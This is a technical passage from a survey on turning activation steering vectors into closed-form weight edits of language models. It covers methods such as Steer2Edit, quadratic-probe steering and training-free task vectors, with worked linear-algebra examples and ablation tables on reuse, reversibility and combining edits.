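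Like run-time amplification, the edit cannot create a feature that is absent. It returns an input with no component along d, such as (4, −3), unchanged. For a general W, the edit has no effect on any input z whose output Wz has no component along d, that is, when dᵀWz = 0. If this holds for every input, the row dᵀW is zero and the edit leaves W unchanged. The brevity test by Glass and colleagues suited this limit, because every prompt asked for a brief answer and so probably produced some activation along the brevity direction for the edit to amplify.

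The equality holds for one layer's output, but not always for the whole stream. Editing every matrix that writes to the stream scales each contribution once, while run-time steering that rescales the entire stream after every layer scales the early contributions repeatedly. With a = 0.1 and 30 layers, this steering multiplies the embedding's component along d by 1.1³⁰, or about 17, whereas the weight edit multiplies it by 1.1. The two methods agree for full removal, since removing a component twice is the same as removing it once. In some models, a block's output is normalised before it is added to the stream, so the edit changes the component that reaches the stream by a different factor.

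The formula does not specify the strength, a. In preliminary tests, Glass and colleagues amplified the brevity direction with a = 1 in every layer, and the models produced degenerate text. One plausible reason is that later layers respond to the enlarged component by producing more of it, which the edit also enlarges. The researchers then optimised a separate strength for each layer, balancing shorter answers against changes in the model's next-token probabilities.

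### Constant offsets and input-dependent maps

A matrix alone cannot store the more common kind of steering, which adds a fixed multiple of d. The edited matrix W′ would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + cd for every input z, but when z is zero, W′z and Wz are both zero, so cd would have to be zero too. A bias can store the offset. It is a fixed vector b that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix, so replacing b with b + cd adds cd to every output. Many current models, including those in the Llama family, have no biases in their attention output matrices and down-projections, so an operator would have to add them and use software that loads them.

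A matrix can still match the offset on average. If μ is the mean input to the layer, the rank-one matrix c dμᵀ/(μᵀμ) adds cd when the input is μ, and its average effect over all inputs is also cd. The effect on individual inputs can differ, so the approximation is good only if most inputs resemble their mean. For example, with μ = (1, 2) and c = 2, the matrix adds 2d to the input (1, 2), nothing to (2, −1), and −2d to (−1, −2).

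Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, combine scaling and an offset in one edit. They begin with a probe, a small classifier that scores an activation x for the presence of a concept such as truthfulness. Their probe is quadratic:

f(x) = xᵀQx + wᵀx + b₀

Its gradient, 2Qx + w, is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Steering moves x by γ times the gradient:

x + γ(2Qx + w) = (I + 2γQ)x + γw

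The push depends on x, yet the result is still a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector, which mathematicians call an affine map. If x is the output of a layer with matrix W and bias b, the operator can fold the map into that layer:

W′ = (I + 2γQ)W, b′ = (I + 2γQ)b + γw

Setting Q to zero leaves a constant offset. Setting w to zero and 2γQ to a ddᵀ gives scaling along d. Zhu and Khalili also prove that no smooth score outside this family can be turned into a fixed weight change this way, because an affine gradient step requires the score to have constant second derivatives, and therefore no terms beyond quadratic ones. With a more complex classifier, the software would have to recompute the steering direction at every token.

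A one-dimensional case shows what the quadratic term adds. Suppose that activations for true statements follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1, and those for false statements follow one with mean 0 and variance 4. The gradient of the best quadratic probe is then

(5 − x)/1 − (0 − x)/4 = 5 − 0.75x

The push is 5 at x = 0, 1.25 at x = 5 and −2.5 at x = 10. It weakens as the activation enters the usual range for true statements and reverses well beyond it, whereas a steering vector applies the same push at every x. If both variances were 1, the gradient would be 5 for every x, the difference between the means. Under these assumptions, a steering vector is the best choice when the two sets of activations vary in the same way and equally in all directions. If the example's original variances were swapped, the gradient would be 1.25 + 0.75x, and the push would grow without limit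 as x rises.

Q is difficult to estimate in a real model because of its size. If activations have 4,096 entries, Q has about 16.8 million. Zhu and Khalili build it from two thin matrices with, for example, 4, 8 or 16 columns each, and train the probe on labelled activations. As in ROME, the method then learns the target by training and computes the weights with a formula. They also give a version without training, which computes Q and w from the mean and covariance of each class. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, so they mix each estimate with a multiple of the identity. If the multiple of the identity replaces each estimate entirely, the method reduces to the difference of means, although this is exact only if both classes have the same average variance.

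Zhu and Khalili describe the result as a standard checkpoint that needs no special code. This is true of the matrix part, but the constant γw has to go into a bias, so for a model without biases, whether the claim holds depends on the loading software. Zhu and Khalili also report that quadratic steering matched or improved on constant vectors in tasks including truthfulness and sycophancy.

### A separate strength for each head and neuron

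Using one strength per layer treats every part of the layer alike. Steer2Edit, by Sun and colleagues, instead divides the matrices into components. An attention block has parallel units called heads, and each component is the set of columns in the output matrix that belong to one head. In an MLP block, each component is the column of the down-projection that belongs to one neuron. The method also needs a steering vector v for each block, which comes from two contrasting sets of the model's outputs. For truthfulness, a second language model sorts the model's answers into truthful and hallucinated ones. For brief reasoning, the sets are the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of the model's solutions to school mathematics problems.

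Each component W receives a rank-one update λukᵀ, where u and k are unit vectors. The derivation fixes the output direction u, then the input direction k, then the strength λ.

For an input z, the update changes the component's output by λu(kᵀz). Sun and colleagues require this change to have no part perpendicular to v. For any vector y perpendicular to v, the part along y is λ(yᵀu)(kᵀz), which is zero for every input only if yᵀu = 0. So u must lie along v, which gives u = d, where d is v scaled to length one. This step assumes that v captures only the behaviour. If v also encodes the wording of an instruction or the topic of the examples, the edit writes that into the weights too. No ablation (a test that removes or replaces one part of a method) covers this choice.

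The input direction determines which inputs trigger the edit. The component already writes along v by an amount vᵀWz, and the edit changes that amount in proportion to kᵀz. Sun and colleagues choose k so that the two quantities correlate as strongly as possible across inputs, ignoring the sign. If k points along Wᵀv, one is a fixed multiple of the other, the correlation is perfect, and no other choice can do better. The assumption is that the edit belongs where the component already writes along v. Substituting both directions gives

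ΔW = (λ/‖Wᵀd‖) d(dᵀW)

This is the scaling edit with a = λ/‖Wᵀd‖ chosen separately for each component. Like that edit, it cannot make a component write along d if the component never did so before. For an MLP neuron the input is a single number, so k is either 1 or −1 and the step determines only a sign.

To set the strengths, the method gives each component a score g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's output for its mean input. The score is 1 if the component writes exactly along v on average, 0 if it writes at right angles to v, and −1 if it writes in the opposite direction. The strengths then maximise the sum, over all components, of

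gλ − ρ(α|λ| + (1 − α)λ²/2)

The first term rewards strengths that match the scores. The penalty on |λ| sets weak ones to zero, and the penalty on λ² restrains large ones. Each component has its own term, so one can solve for each strength separately. For a positive λ, the derivative is g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ. It reaches zero at λ = (g − ρα)/(ρ(1 − α)), which is positive only if g exceeds ρα. Negative strengths mirror this, and between the two cases the best strength is zero:

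λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.3. Scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4 then give strengths of 1, 0 and about −0.67.

For the mean input, every nonzero edit pushes the output towards v. A component that writes against v on average gets a negative strength, which reduces how much it writes against v and so does not weaken the behaviour.

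The strength step treats components as acting independently and uses each one's average alignment with v to measure how much it matters. A head that contributes by passing information to a later head, without writing along v, gets no edit. The cosine also doesn't depend on the size of the output, so a component with a tiny output can score as highly as one with a large output.

Sun and colleagues replaced one part of the method at a time. The averages below cover six models, two each for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards), truthfulness and short reasoning. Behaviour scores run from 0 to 1. Utility is accuracy on other tasks or, for short reasoning, on the reasoning problems. The last two columns cover truthfulness in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which scored 40.3% on truthfulness and 65.8% on utility before any edit.

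| Version | Average behaviour score | Average utility | Llama 3 truthfulness | Llama 3 utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.786 | 0.544 | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| Input direction: the mean input | 0.761 | 0.406 | 50.4% | 25.3% |
| Input direction: the one W amplifies most | 0.589 | 0.592 | 39.6% | 65.1% |
| Score: dot product instead of cosine | 0.413 | 0.094 | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| Strength: top components by a hard cut-off | 0.606 | 0.447 | 51.3% | 58.2% |
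| Strength: no penalty on \|λ\| | 0.350 | 0.217 | 58.0% | 0.0% |

In Llama 3, an edit that responded to the input direction W amplifies most left truthfulness unchanged. An edit that responded to the mean input raised truthfulness almost as much as the full method did, but cut utility by more than half, probably because most inputs resemble the mean enough to trigger the edit.

Without the penalty on |λ|, the edit changed nearly every component. Llama 3 then had the highest truthfulness score in the table but answered none of the utility questions correctly. The truthfulness test measures only which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, and a badly damaged model can still do well on that. A behaviour score is therefore of little use without a utility score.

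The dot product did worst on average. In a Qwen reasoning model with 4 billion weights, it cut reasoning to an average of 21 tokens and accuracy to 0.13%. Sun and colleagues say this happens because activations are much larger in some layers than in others, so those layers dominate the edit. The failure may also come partly from the test's design, because they held the rest of the method constant. If that included ρ and α, they applied settings suited to cosines, which never exceed 1, to numbers that can be much larger.

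The full method was not the best version in every test. Sun and colleagues rank the versions by behaviour multiplied by utility. For truthfulness in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, the full method scored 25.3, while using the direction that W amplifies most scored 27.3 and removing the sparsity penalty scored 26.2. For short reasoning in OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, the hard cut-off gave 4,356 tokens at 71.6% accuracy, and the full method gave 4,445 tokens at 72.1%. The ablations support the design on average across these six models, but they don't show that every step is necessary for a given model.

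The strengths also differed by behaviour. Truthfulness edits changed a few attention heads, and in Gemma 2 most of these edits were negative. Edits for shorter reasoning changed many MLP neurons. In the Qwen model, the attention edits had so little effect that the final version left them out. The signs matter in that model, since replacing the input direction, which could affect only the signs, lengthened the average reasoning from 3,467 to 5,351 tokens.

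### Task vectors without fine-tuning

Scaling and Steer2Edit both depend on what a matrix already writes along d. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) remove that dependence in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They aim for a weight difference that an operator can add, subtract and combine like a task vector, without fine-tuning a second model.

The construction uses the singular value decomposition of W:

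W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is the output direction to which W sends it, and σᵢ is the gain. The input directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. With μ as the mean input, the row of the update is

q = sign(μᵀv₁)σ₁v₁ + sign(μᵀv₂)σ₂v₂ + …

and the edit is

W′ = W + β dqᵀ

The row gives each input direction the same gain as W does. The signs orient the directions so that the mean input has no negative component along any of them.

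Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its input directions are the two axes, with gains 2 and 1. For μ = (1, 2) both signs are positive, so q = (2, 1). The squared length of q is 5, and the squares of the entries of W also sum to 5. These two quantities are always equal, because both are the sum of the squared gains. Since d has length one, dqᵀ is as large as W by this measure, so β = 0.05 always gives a change 5% as large as the matrix. In Steer2Edit, the size of the update is |λ| regardless of the size of the component. Perin and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.05, and for sycophancy in an 8-billion-weight Llama model they used 0.05 on the attention output matrices of six middle layers.

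The signs guarantee the direction of the push on the mean input. The update dqᵀ turns μ into d(qᵀμ), and

qᵀμ = σ₁|μᵀv₁| + σ₂|μᵀv₂| + …

In the example this is 2 + 2 = 4, so the push is 4d before multiplication by β. Perin and colleagues state that the number is always positive, but they prove only that it is never negative. It is zero if Wμ = 0, which is unlikely in a trained model.

Because the update is linear, the average push over all inputs equals the push on the mean input, but the push on a single input can differ. The input (−1, 2) gets no push, and (−2, 1) gets −3d, which is in the wrong direction. W maps the input (2, −3) to (4, −3), which has no component along d = (0.6, 0.8), so scaling that component would change nothing. The edit still adds d, because qᵀz = 4 − 3 = 1. It can therefore add the behaviour direction to outputs that had no component along it. The model's answer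 changes only if later layers respond to that direction.

This means that editing the matrix only approximates a constant offset, because the offset it produces varies from input to input. That variation may be useful. When Perin and colleagues compared the edit with run-time steering at the same layer and position, the edit had the better trade-off between changing behaviour and preserving general knowledge.

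Combining edits is simple if they share the same row. As q does not depend on d, two behaviours with directions d₁ and d₂ give

β₁d₁qᵀ + β₂d₂qᵀ = (β₁d₁ + β₂d₂)qᵀ

A negative β reverses the direction of a behaviour's edit. If both edits use the same mean input, adding the weight differences is the same as adding the steering vectors first and converting the sum. Suppose the second behaviour has the mean (1, −2) instead. Its row is (2, −1), and since 2 − 2 = 0, its edit has no effect on the input (1, 2). For inputs like (1, 2), the combined edit would then push towards the first behaviour only. Perin and colleagues estimate a separate mean for each behaviour, from the same answers that give the steering vector. They acknowledge that their combinations are only approximately linear, but report that combined edits still worked.

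Other formulas share these properties. Replacing q with a vector along μ of the same length would give an update with the same size, the same linearity under a shared mean, and a larger push on the mean input. In the example, that vector is (1, 2) and the push is 5d instead of 4d. The reasons to prefer the singular value construction are therefore experimental results and the idea that the gains show which inputs are important for the matrix. The ablation by Sun and colleagues gives some indirect support, since using the mean input as the row damaged utility, although they applied it in a different edit with different strengths.

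### A prompt written as weights

Mazzawi and colleagues start from a prompt's effect instead of a steering vector. They build on a proof by Dherin and colleagues (2025) that, within one transformer block, a weight change can exactly reproduce an instruction's effect if the change is allowed to differ from token to token.

Let a be the attention output at some token without the instruction, and a + δ the output at the same token with it. The first matrix of the MLP, called W here, then receives a + δ instead of a. (This leaves out normalisation, which the full method has to handle.) To get the same result without the instruction, one needs a patch Δ for which (W + Δ)a = W(a + δ), and therefore Δa = Wδ. A rank-one matrix does this:

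Δ = Wδaᵀ/(aᵀa)

The stream also carries the attention output past the MLP, so the patch has a second part that adds δ to the block's final bias. With both parts, the block returns exactly what it would have returned with the instruction in the prompt.

Suppose W is the identity and one token has a = (1, 2) and δ = (1, 0). Its patch has rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0), and it maps a to δ. A second token has a = (2, 1) and needs δ = (0, 1), but the first patch returns (0.8, 0), which is wrong in both entries. The second token needs its own patch, and so does almost every other token in every text.

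A checkpoint holds only one set of weights, so Mazzawi and colleagues look for a single patch that fits many tokens as well as possible. For the bias, the best constant in the least-squares sense is the mean of the δs, here (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither token's δ. This mean is a steering vector for the instruction. Mazzawi and colleagues conclude that the result justifies averaging contrasting activations. It shows that no other constant comes closer to the prompt's effect on the activations, but not that any constant comes close enough to reproduce the behaviour.

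For the matrix, the best fit over tokens i is

Δ = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This has the same form as the edits to facts, with attention outputs as keys and the missing changes as targets. In the example, the fitted matrix has rows (−1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3) and produces the missing change for both tokens exactly. An exact fit is always possible for two tokens in two dimensions unless one attention output is a multiple of the other. With many more tokens than dimensions, the fit is only approximate.

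This compromise loses information because the change that an instruction causes at a token depends on the surrounding text. Two tokens with the same a may need different values of δ, but a fixed matrix must give them the same one. An instruction to be brief might matter a lot where the model could end its answer and hardly at all in the middle of a word, but an average spreads its effect over both. A fixed matrix also acts on every input, including those for which nobody would have given the instruction.

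Fitting a patch to a real model takes repeated steps because a patch in one layer changes the input to later layers. Mazzawi and colleagues run the original model with the instruction and the patched model without it, then fit the difference layer by layer. They apply only a fraction of each update before moving to the next batch, and they penalise large patches to limit overfitting. Ten examples were enough for the instructions to add or multiply numbers, and the patch lost no accuracy on those tasks.

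The fixed patch loses some of the prompt's performance on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 97.4% with the prompt to 92.7% with the patch for translating French words into English, from 98.4% to 95.0% for Spanish, and from 79.0% to 47.6% for naming a country's capital. When rewriting toxic comments politely, the patched model removed toxicity as well as the prompted one (6.2% of outputs remained toxic, compared with 6.7%), but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions (a similarity score of 62.2, compared with 68.1). The size of the loss may vary because adding numbers requires much the same change for every input, whereas recalling a capital requires a change that depends on the country.

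In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do the reverse and convert a weight difference into a steering vector. They take a LoRA difference, multiply it by a strength s, and compute how fast the activations change as s rises from zero. This rate depends on the input, so they average it over a sample of activations. Treating the change as proportional to s can introduce an error, and their bound on it grows with the square of s. Averaging can introduce a second error, and their bound on its mean square is L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample and Q limits how quickly the rate of change varies with the input.

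When a single layer's weights change by ΔW, the average change at that layer's output is ΔWμ. This is (dᵀWμ)d for scaling along d and (qᵀμ)d for the construction by Perin and colleagues, so both are multiples of d. The two edits differ in their rows, which determine the inputs they act on, and converting the edits back to steering vectors discards that difference.

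## What makes an edited checkpoint reusable

Researchers who turn steering vectors into weight edits usually justify the extra step by saying that the result is reusable. Perin and colleagues want an edit to leave the standard forward pass intact so that ordinary serving and fine-tuning software keeps working, and Sun and colleagues make the same case for Steer2Edit. The argument has five premises: the edited model runs in standard software, making the edit takes only forward passes, the weight difference is small enough to share, an operator can undo it, and several differences fit into one checkpoint. All five are at least partly true, but most also hold for fine-tuning. They therefore support editing weights over steering activations more strongly than they support closed-form editing over fine-tuning.

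### Running the checkpoint and making it

An edited checkpoint contains the same matrices as the original, in the same shapes, so software that loads one also loads the other, unless the edit adds a bias. The same is true of a fully fine-tuned checkpoint and of a LoRA model after merging.

An operator who edits a checkpoint gives up the control over individual requests that activation steering allows. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fits steering vectors to image generators and multiplies each vector by a strength that can change while the weights stay the same. With steering, one copy of a language model could give brief answers to one user and long answers to another, and leave a third user's answers unchanged. To do the same with edited checkpoints, the operator has to keep three copies in memory or reload weights between requests.

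Storing the difference separately recovers some of this control. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight, and a closed-form rank-one edit has the same form. An operator can save the edit's column and row as the two factors of a LoRA and use adapter-serving software to switch the edit on or off or rescale it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to the 16.8 million the matrix already requires. But the operator again depends on software that does extra computation at run time, which merging was meant to avoid.

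Closed-form behaviour edits mainly save memory. Full fine-tuning with Adam keeps a gradient and two running averages for every weight, so a machine that can run a model may be unable to train it. LoRA reduces this difference because it keeps these extra numbers only for its small factors. Making an edit also involves more than applying the formula. Perin and colleagues had the model write answers to contrasting prompts and used a second language model to discard unsuitable ones. They then built and tested several edited models for each behaviour, and kept the edit with the highest behaviour score among those whose answers scored at least 70 for coherence.

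For editing facts, fine-tuning can be faster than closed-form methods. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, timed several methods on 3,000 question-and-answer facts. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, fine-tuning a single matrix took 0.27 seconds per fact, compared with 9.9 seconds for MEMIT and 12.3 for AlphaEdit. They attribute the difference mainly to the extra matrix calculations in the closed-form methods.

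### The size of the weight difference

The residual stream of that Llama model has 4,096 entries, and each of its attention output matrices is 4,096 by 4,096. The table shows the storage needed for a change to one such matrix at two bytes per number.

| What the operator stores | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The full matrix | 16,777,216 | 33.6 MB |
| A difference of rank 8 | 65,536 | 131 KB |
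| A difference of rank 1 | 8,192 | 16.4 KB |
| A behaviour direction and a strength | 4,097 | 8.2 KB |

The whole checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes. The sycophancy edit by Perin and colleagues changed six attention output matrices, so its columns and rows fit into less than 100 kilobytes. A scaling edit takes even less space, because anyone with the original checkpoint can compute the row dᵀW from it. If every matrix uses the same direction and strength, 4,097 numbers describe the edit to the whole model.

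Steer2Edit makes a rank-one edit to each matrix it changes, even though it gives each head and neuron its own update. All the components of a block share one steering vector, so their updates have the same column d. Placing their rows side by side gives a single row for the whole matrix, and the complete edit is the product of d and that row.

A rank-one closed-form edit to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be stored as 8,192 numbers. A rank-one LoRA needs the same amount, because the saving comes from the low rank. Closed-form edits lose this saving when they store many facts, because the rank of a MEMIT weight difference can equal the number of facts. At rank 2,048, the two factors take up as much space as the full matrix.

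### Undoing an edit

An operator who stored a weight difference can subtract it, whether it came from a formula or from training. Scaling edits offer another option. Someone who has only the edited matrix, but knows d and a, can often calculate the original. The edit is

W′ = (I + a ddᵀ)W

and for any a other than −1, multiplying by another matrix of the same kind reverses it:

W = (I − (a/(1 + a)) ddᵀ)W′

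Multiplying the two brackets confirms this. Since dᵀd = 1, the coefficient of ddᵀ is a − a/(1 + a) − a²/(1 + a), which is zero, so the product is I. For a = −0.5, the reversing strength is 1, so doubling the component undoes halving it. In the earlier example with d = (0.6, 0.8), suppression by half turned the identity into the matrix with rows (0.82, −0.24) and (−0.24, 0.68). Amplifying that matrix with a = 1 gives back the identity.

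With a = −1 the formula divides by zero, and no other formula can replace it. Full projection removes the row dᵀW, and many different matrices lead to the same result. For any row rᵀ,

(I − ddᵀ)(W + drᵀ) = (I − ddᵀ)W

because (I − ddᵀ)d = 0. In the example, projection turns the identity into the matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It does the same to the matrix with rows (1.6, 0) and (0.8, 1), so the edited weights cannot reveal which of the two was the original. The loss is small, however. An operator who saves dᵀW before the edit, which takes 4,096 numbers per matrix, can restore the original by adding d(dᵀW).

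Rounding limits all of these methods. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart and those just below 1 are about 0.0039 apart. If an edit adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 later gives about 0.996, so undoing the edit changes a weight that the edit left unchanged. Near-total suppression magnifies such errors, since reversing a = −0.99 multiplies the remaining component and any rounding error in it by 100. Exact restoration therefore requires a copy of the original weights or a difference that the operator never merged into them.

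*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) makes the stronger claim that changes to shared weights are structurally irreversible without a saved copy. Konduru compared direct weight changes with removable adapters in two Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights. To score recovery, he divided the model's divergence from the original after rollback by its divergence before rollback, and subtracted the result from 1. Removing the adapter scored 1, within numerical precision, and direct changes scored 0. Both scores follow from the design. The adapter never changed the base weights, and, as Konduru explains, the rollback of direct changes restored nothing because there was no saved copy. Partial suppression is a counterexample to the general claim, because it changes shared weights directly but anyone who knows d and a can reverse it. The claim does apply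 to someone who receives an edited checkpoint without d and a, who would need a saved copy to undo the edit.

### Adding several behaviours together

An operator can combine several behaviours in one checkpoint by adding their Training-Free Task Vectors, the edits by Perin and colleagues, though the result is only approximate when the behaviours' mean inputs differ. Perin and colleagues tested this by suppressing three traits at once in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. They used system prompts to ask the model to show each trait, and a language model judged how strongly the answers did so. The table compares the sum of the three edits with the same sum for other methods. Lower is better for the traits, and higher is better for the two accuracy scores.

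| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Training-Free Task Vectors | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.51 | 12.46 | 2.11 | 39.32 | 32.30 |
| Run-time steering | 17.05 | 56.22 | 28.34 | 67.04 | 55.04 |
| Fine-tuned task vectors | 0.25 | 44.71 | 6.16 | 59.62 | 32.90 |
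| Contrastive weight steering | 0.00 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 61.39 | 1.52 |

The failures have different causes. With contrastive weight steering, the hallucination edit alone had already cut mathematics accuracy to 0.30%. The Steer2Edit and task-vector edits each left it above 72% when applied separately, so the damage there came from combining them. Steer2Edit did about as badly as the fine-tuned differences, so having a closed form did not guarantee that edits would combine well. Strength may explain part of the gap. Perin and colleagues chose every method's strength for amplifying a trait and then reversed the sign, and a strength that is safe for one edit may be too high when three are combined.

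Their own edits reduced accuracy more in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, where the sum of three lowered mathematics accuracy from 78.54% to 69.60%. The hallucination edit alone lowered it to 72.63%, which accounts for most of the loss. The traits also overlap. In Llama, suppressing hallucination alone reduced the evil score from 95.42 to 26.22 and the sycophancy score from 92.06 to 50.57. Three edits with overlapping effects are easier to combine than edits with opposing aims, such as one for brevity and one for thorough explanation.

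### Moving an edit to another model

Reuse can mean copying the checkpoint, applying its weight difference to a related model, or repeating the edit or fine-tuning on a different model. A copy behaves the same as the original, whether the weights were changed by closed-form editing or by fine-tuning.

Applying a stored difference to another model requires the two models to use their weights in the same way. Suppose further fine-tuning changes a matrix W in the original model to W + E. Adding the stored scaling edit a d(dᵀW) then differs from recomputing the edit for the new matrix by a d(dᵀE), which is small if the fine-tuning changed little along d. With a = −1, the copied edit leaves in place the component dᵀE that the fine-tuning added along d.

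Models trained independently usually lack this correspondence. Swapping two neurons' weights in both matrices of an MLP block leaves the block's output unchanged but moves the column that an edit should change. Two training runs can differ in many such ways even when they learn similar computations.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, compared copying a weight difference with repeating the procedure that produced it. In their system, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) studies a small trained network and writes a program that changes its weights. The program reads the network's weights W and some information I about the task, such as a rule or labelled examples, and returns new weights:

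W′ = p(W, I)

Each candidate program may run the network, measure activations and solve closed-form fits, but it may not use gradients. The language model can check up to eight candidates against labelled examples, and the system keeps the best one that doesn't damage existing behaviour beyond a set limit. The finished program runs without the language model.

The reuse experiment used image classifiers with 3.7 million weights, which sort small pictures into ten classes. They had to recognise pictures despite heavy noise or low contrast, given 64 labelled examples of the degraded pictures and 64 clean ones. One program measured how noise shifts the activations, then rewrote two little-used neurons in each of three blocks to subtract that shift only from activations outside the normal range for clean pictures. This raised accuracy on noisy pictures by 32.68 points without lowering accuracy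 on clean ones. The gain came from the rewritten neurons, since removing their contribution returned the network to its original accuracy.

Li and colleagues ran each of ten such programs on five other networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each program's average gain was between 83% and 110% of its original gain, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed within one point of its original value in 48 of 50 cases. Copying the weight differences had almost no effect, with average changes between −1.42 and +0.01 points. The table gives the average gain in points for the first program of each kind, with the share of the original gain in brackets.

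| Reused on five other networks | Noise | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| The program | +28.57 (87%) | +16.04 (92%) |
| The best fine-tuning settings | +20.79 (89%) | +8.09 (98%) |
| The program's weight difference | −0.10 | −0.56 |

The program succeeds because it measures each network again. On one network, it rewrote neurons in blocks 2, 3 and 6 instead of 2, 4 and 6, and the activation level at which the correction starts also varied between networks. Even when neurons were matched by their activations before copying, the copied noise edit still gained nothing and the contrast edit gained only 4.17 points. Copying worked much better between networks that shared their starting weights. On five larger classifiers fine-tuned from the same model, the copied differences kept 96% and 87% of the gain from rerunning the programs.

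When every method was limited in how much accuracy it could lose on clean pictures, fine-tuning settings were about as portable as the programs, although their gains were smaller. Without the limit, the best fine-tuning run on the original network had a net gain (the gain on noisy pictures plus the change on clean ones) of 29.11 points, close to the program's 32.79. The experiment therefore shows that both training procedures and programs transfer better than a stored difference. It doesn't cover large language models or networks with different architectures.

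One fine-tuning procedure has worked across language models of different sizes. Yang and colleagues found a good matrix to train in layer 6 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained the same kind of matrix in models with up to 72 billion parameters, at either the same layer or the same relative depth. Each model learnt 1,000 new facts with at least 98.6% success. Perin and colleagues applied their formula to four families of language models, but note that its performance depends on which layers and matrices are edited. Anyone who applies a closed-form procedure to another model may have to choose the layers and matrices again.

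### Many edits in one checkpoint

A checkpoint that stays in use will probably need more than one change. Successive least-squares edits interfere because each one protects ordinary text but not the edits before it. Suppose a ROME edit has set the output for the key k₁ to v₁, and W₁ is the resulting matrix. Another edit, for the key k₂ and the target v₂, changes the output for the old key to

v₁ + (v₂ − W₁k₂) × (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁)/(k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

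The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap after C⁻¹ has reduced the weight of directions that are common in ordinary text. The edit also changes the value stored for the old fact, unless the overlap is zero or the new fact needs no change.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, C was the identity, and the edit for the key (1, 0) changed the lower row of the matrix from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The next key is (0.6, 0.8), and its desired output is (0.6, 0.4). The matrix currently returns (0.6, 1.4), so the edit subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the lower row, which becomes (0.4, 0.2). The new key now gives the right output, but the old key gives (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 1). A lower row of (1, −0.25) would give the right output for both keys, but the later edit doesn't produce it because its objective doesn't include the earlier fact.

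*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a long series of edits to GPT-2 XL, the sum of the absolute values of the edited matrix's entries grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, whereas fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. The measure is crude, since a matrix can change a lot while this sum stays constant, but growth on that scale indicates damage. Xu and colleagues reduce the growth by restricting each target's change to the entries that matter most for the new fact. This preserved more than 70% of the model's general abilities.

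In WeightCode, a later edit overwrote part of an earlier one. Li and colleagues applied a program that edits the network for noisy pictures, then one for low-contrast pictures that had been written for the original network. The contrast program searched for neurons that were idle on clean pictures and overwrote the two that the noise program had rewritten in one block. The network then misclassified 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test pictures that it had previously got right. When the language model instead wrote contrast programs for the edited network, and its checks included noisy pictures, six programs raised accuracy on low-contrast pictures by 5.23 to 14.50 points and changed accuracy on noisy pictures by at most 0.23 points.

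Repeating the earlier edits also works. In the two-dimensional example, applying both edits in turn leaves an error of 0.6 for the old key after one round, 0.216 after two and 0.078 after three, and the lower row approaches (1, −0.25). Fine-tuning normally makes many passes over all its examples. Yang and colleagues found that research on model editing had often left out these repeated passes. The usual fine-tuning baseline trained on each fact until the model had learnt it, then never returned to it.

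The experiment compared this procedure with repeated passes over all the facts. Both updated on one fact at a time, and the other settings were the same. The results below are for 1,000 facts and FT-M, a baseline that fine-tunes the location chosen by earlier editing research. General ability is the average score on five standard tests.

| Model | Training order | Edited facts | Paraphrases | General ability | General ability before editing |
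|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | One fact after another | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Repeated passes | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | One fact after another | 41.1% | 24.6% | 18.1 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Repeated passes | 100.0% | 83.5% | 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | One fact after another | 58.7% | 34.6% | 25.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Repeated passes | 99.8% | 77.6% | 34.3 | 58.5 |

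Yang and colleagues divided the 1,000 facts into five groups to see whether later facts were overwriting earlier ones. After training on the facts one after another, Llama reproduced 51% of the first group and 96% of the last. With repeated passes over the facts, it reproduced at least 97% of every group.

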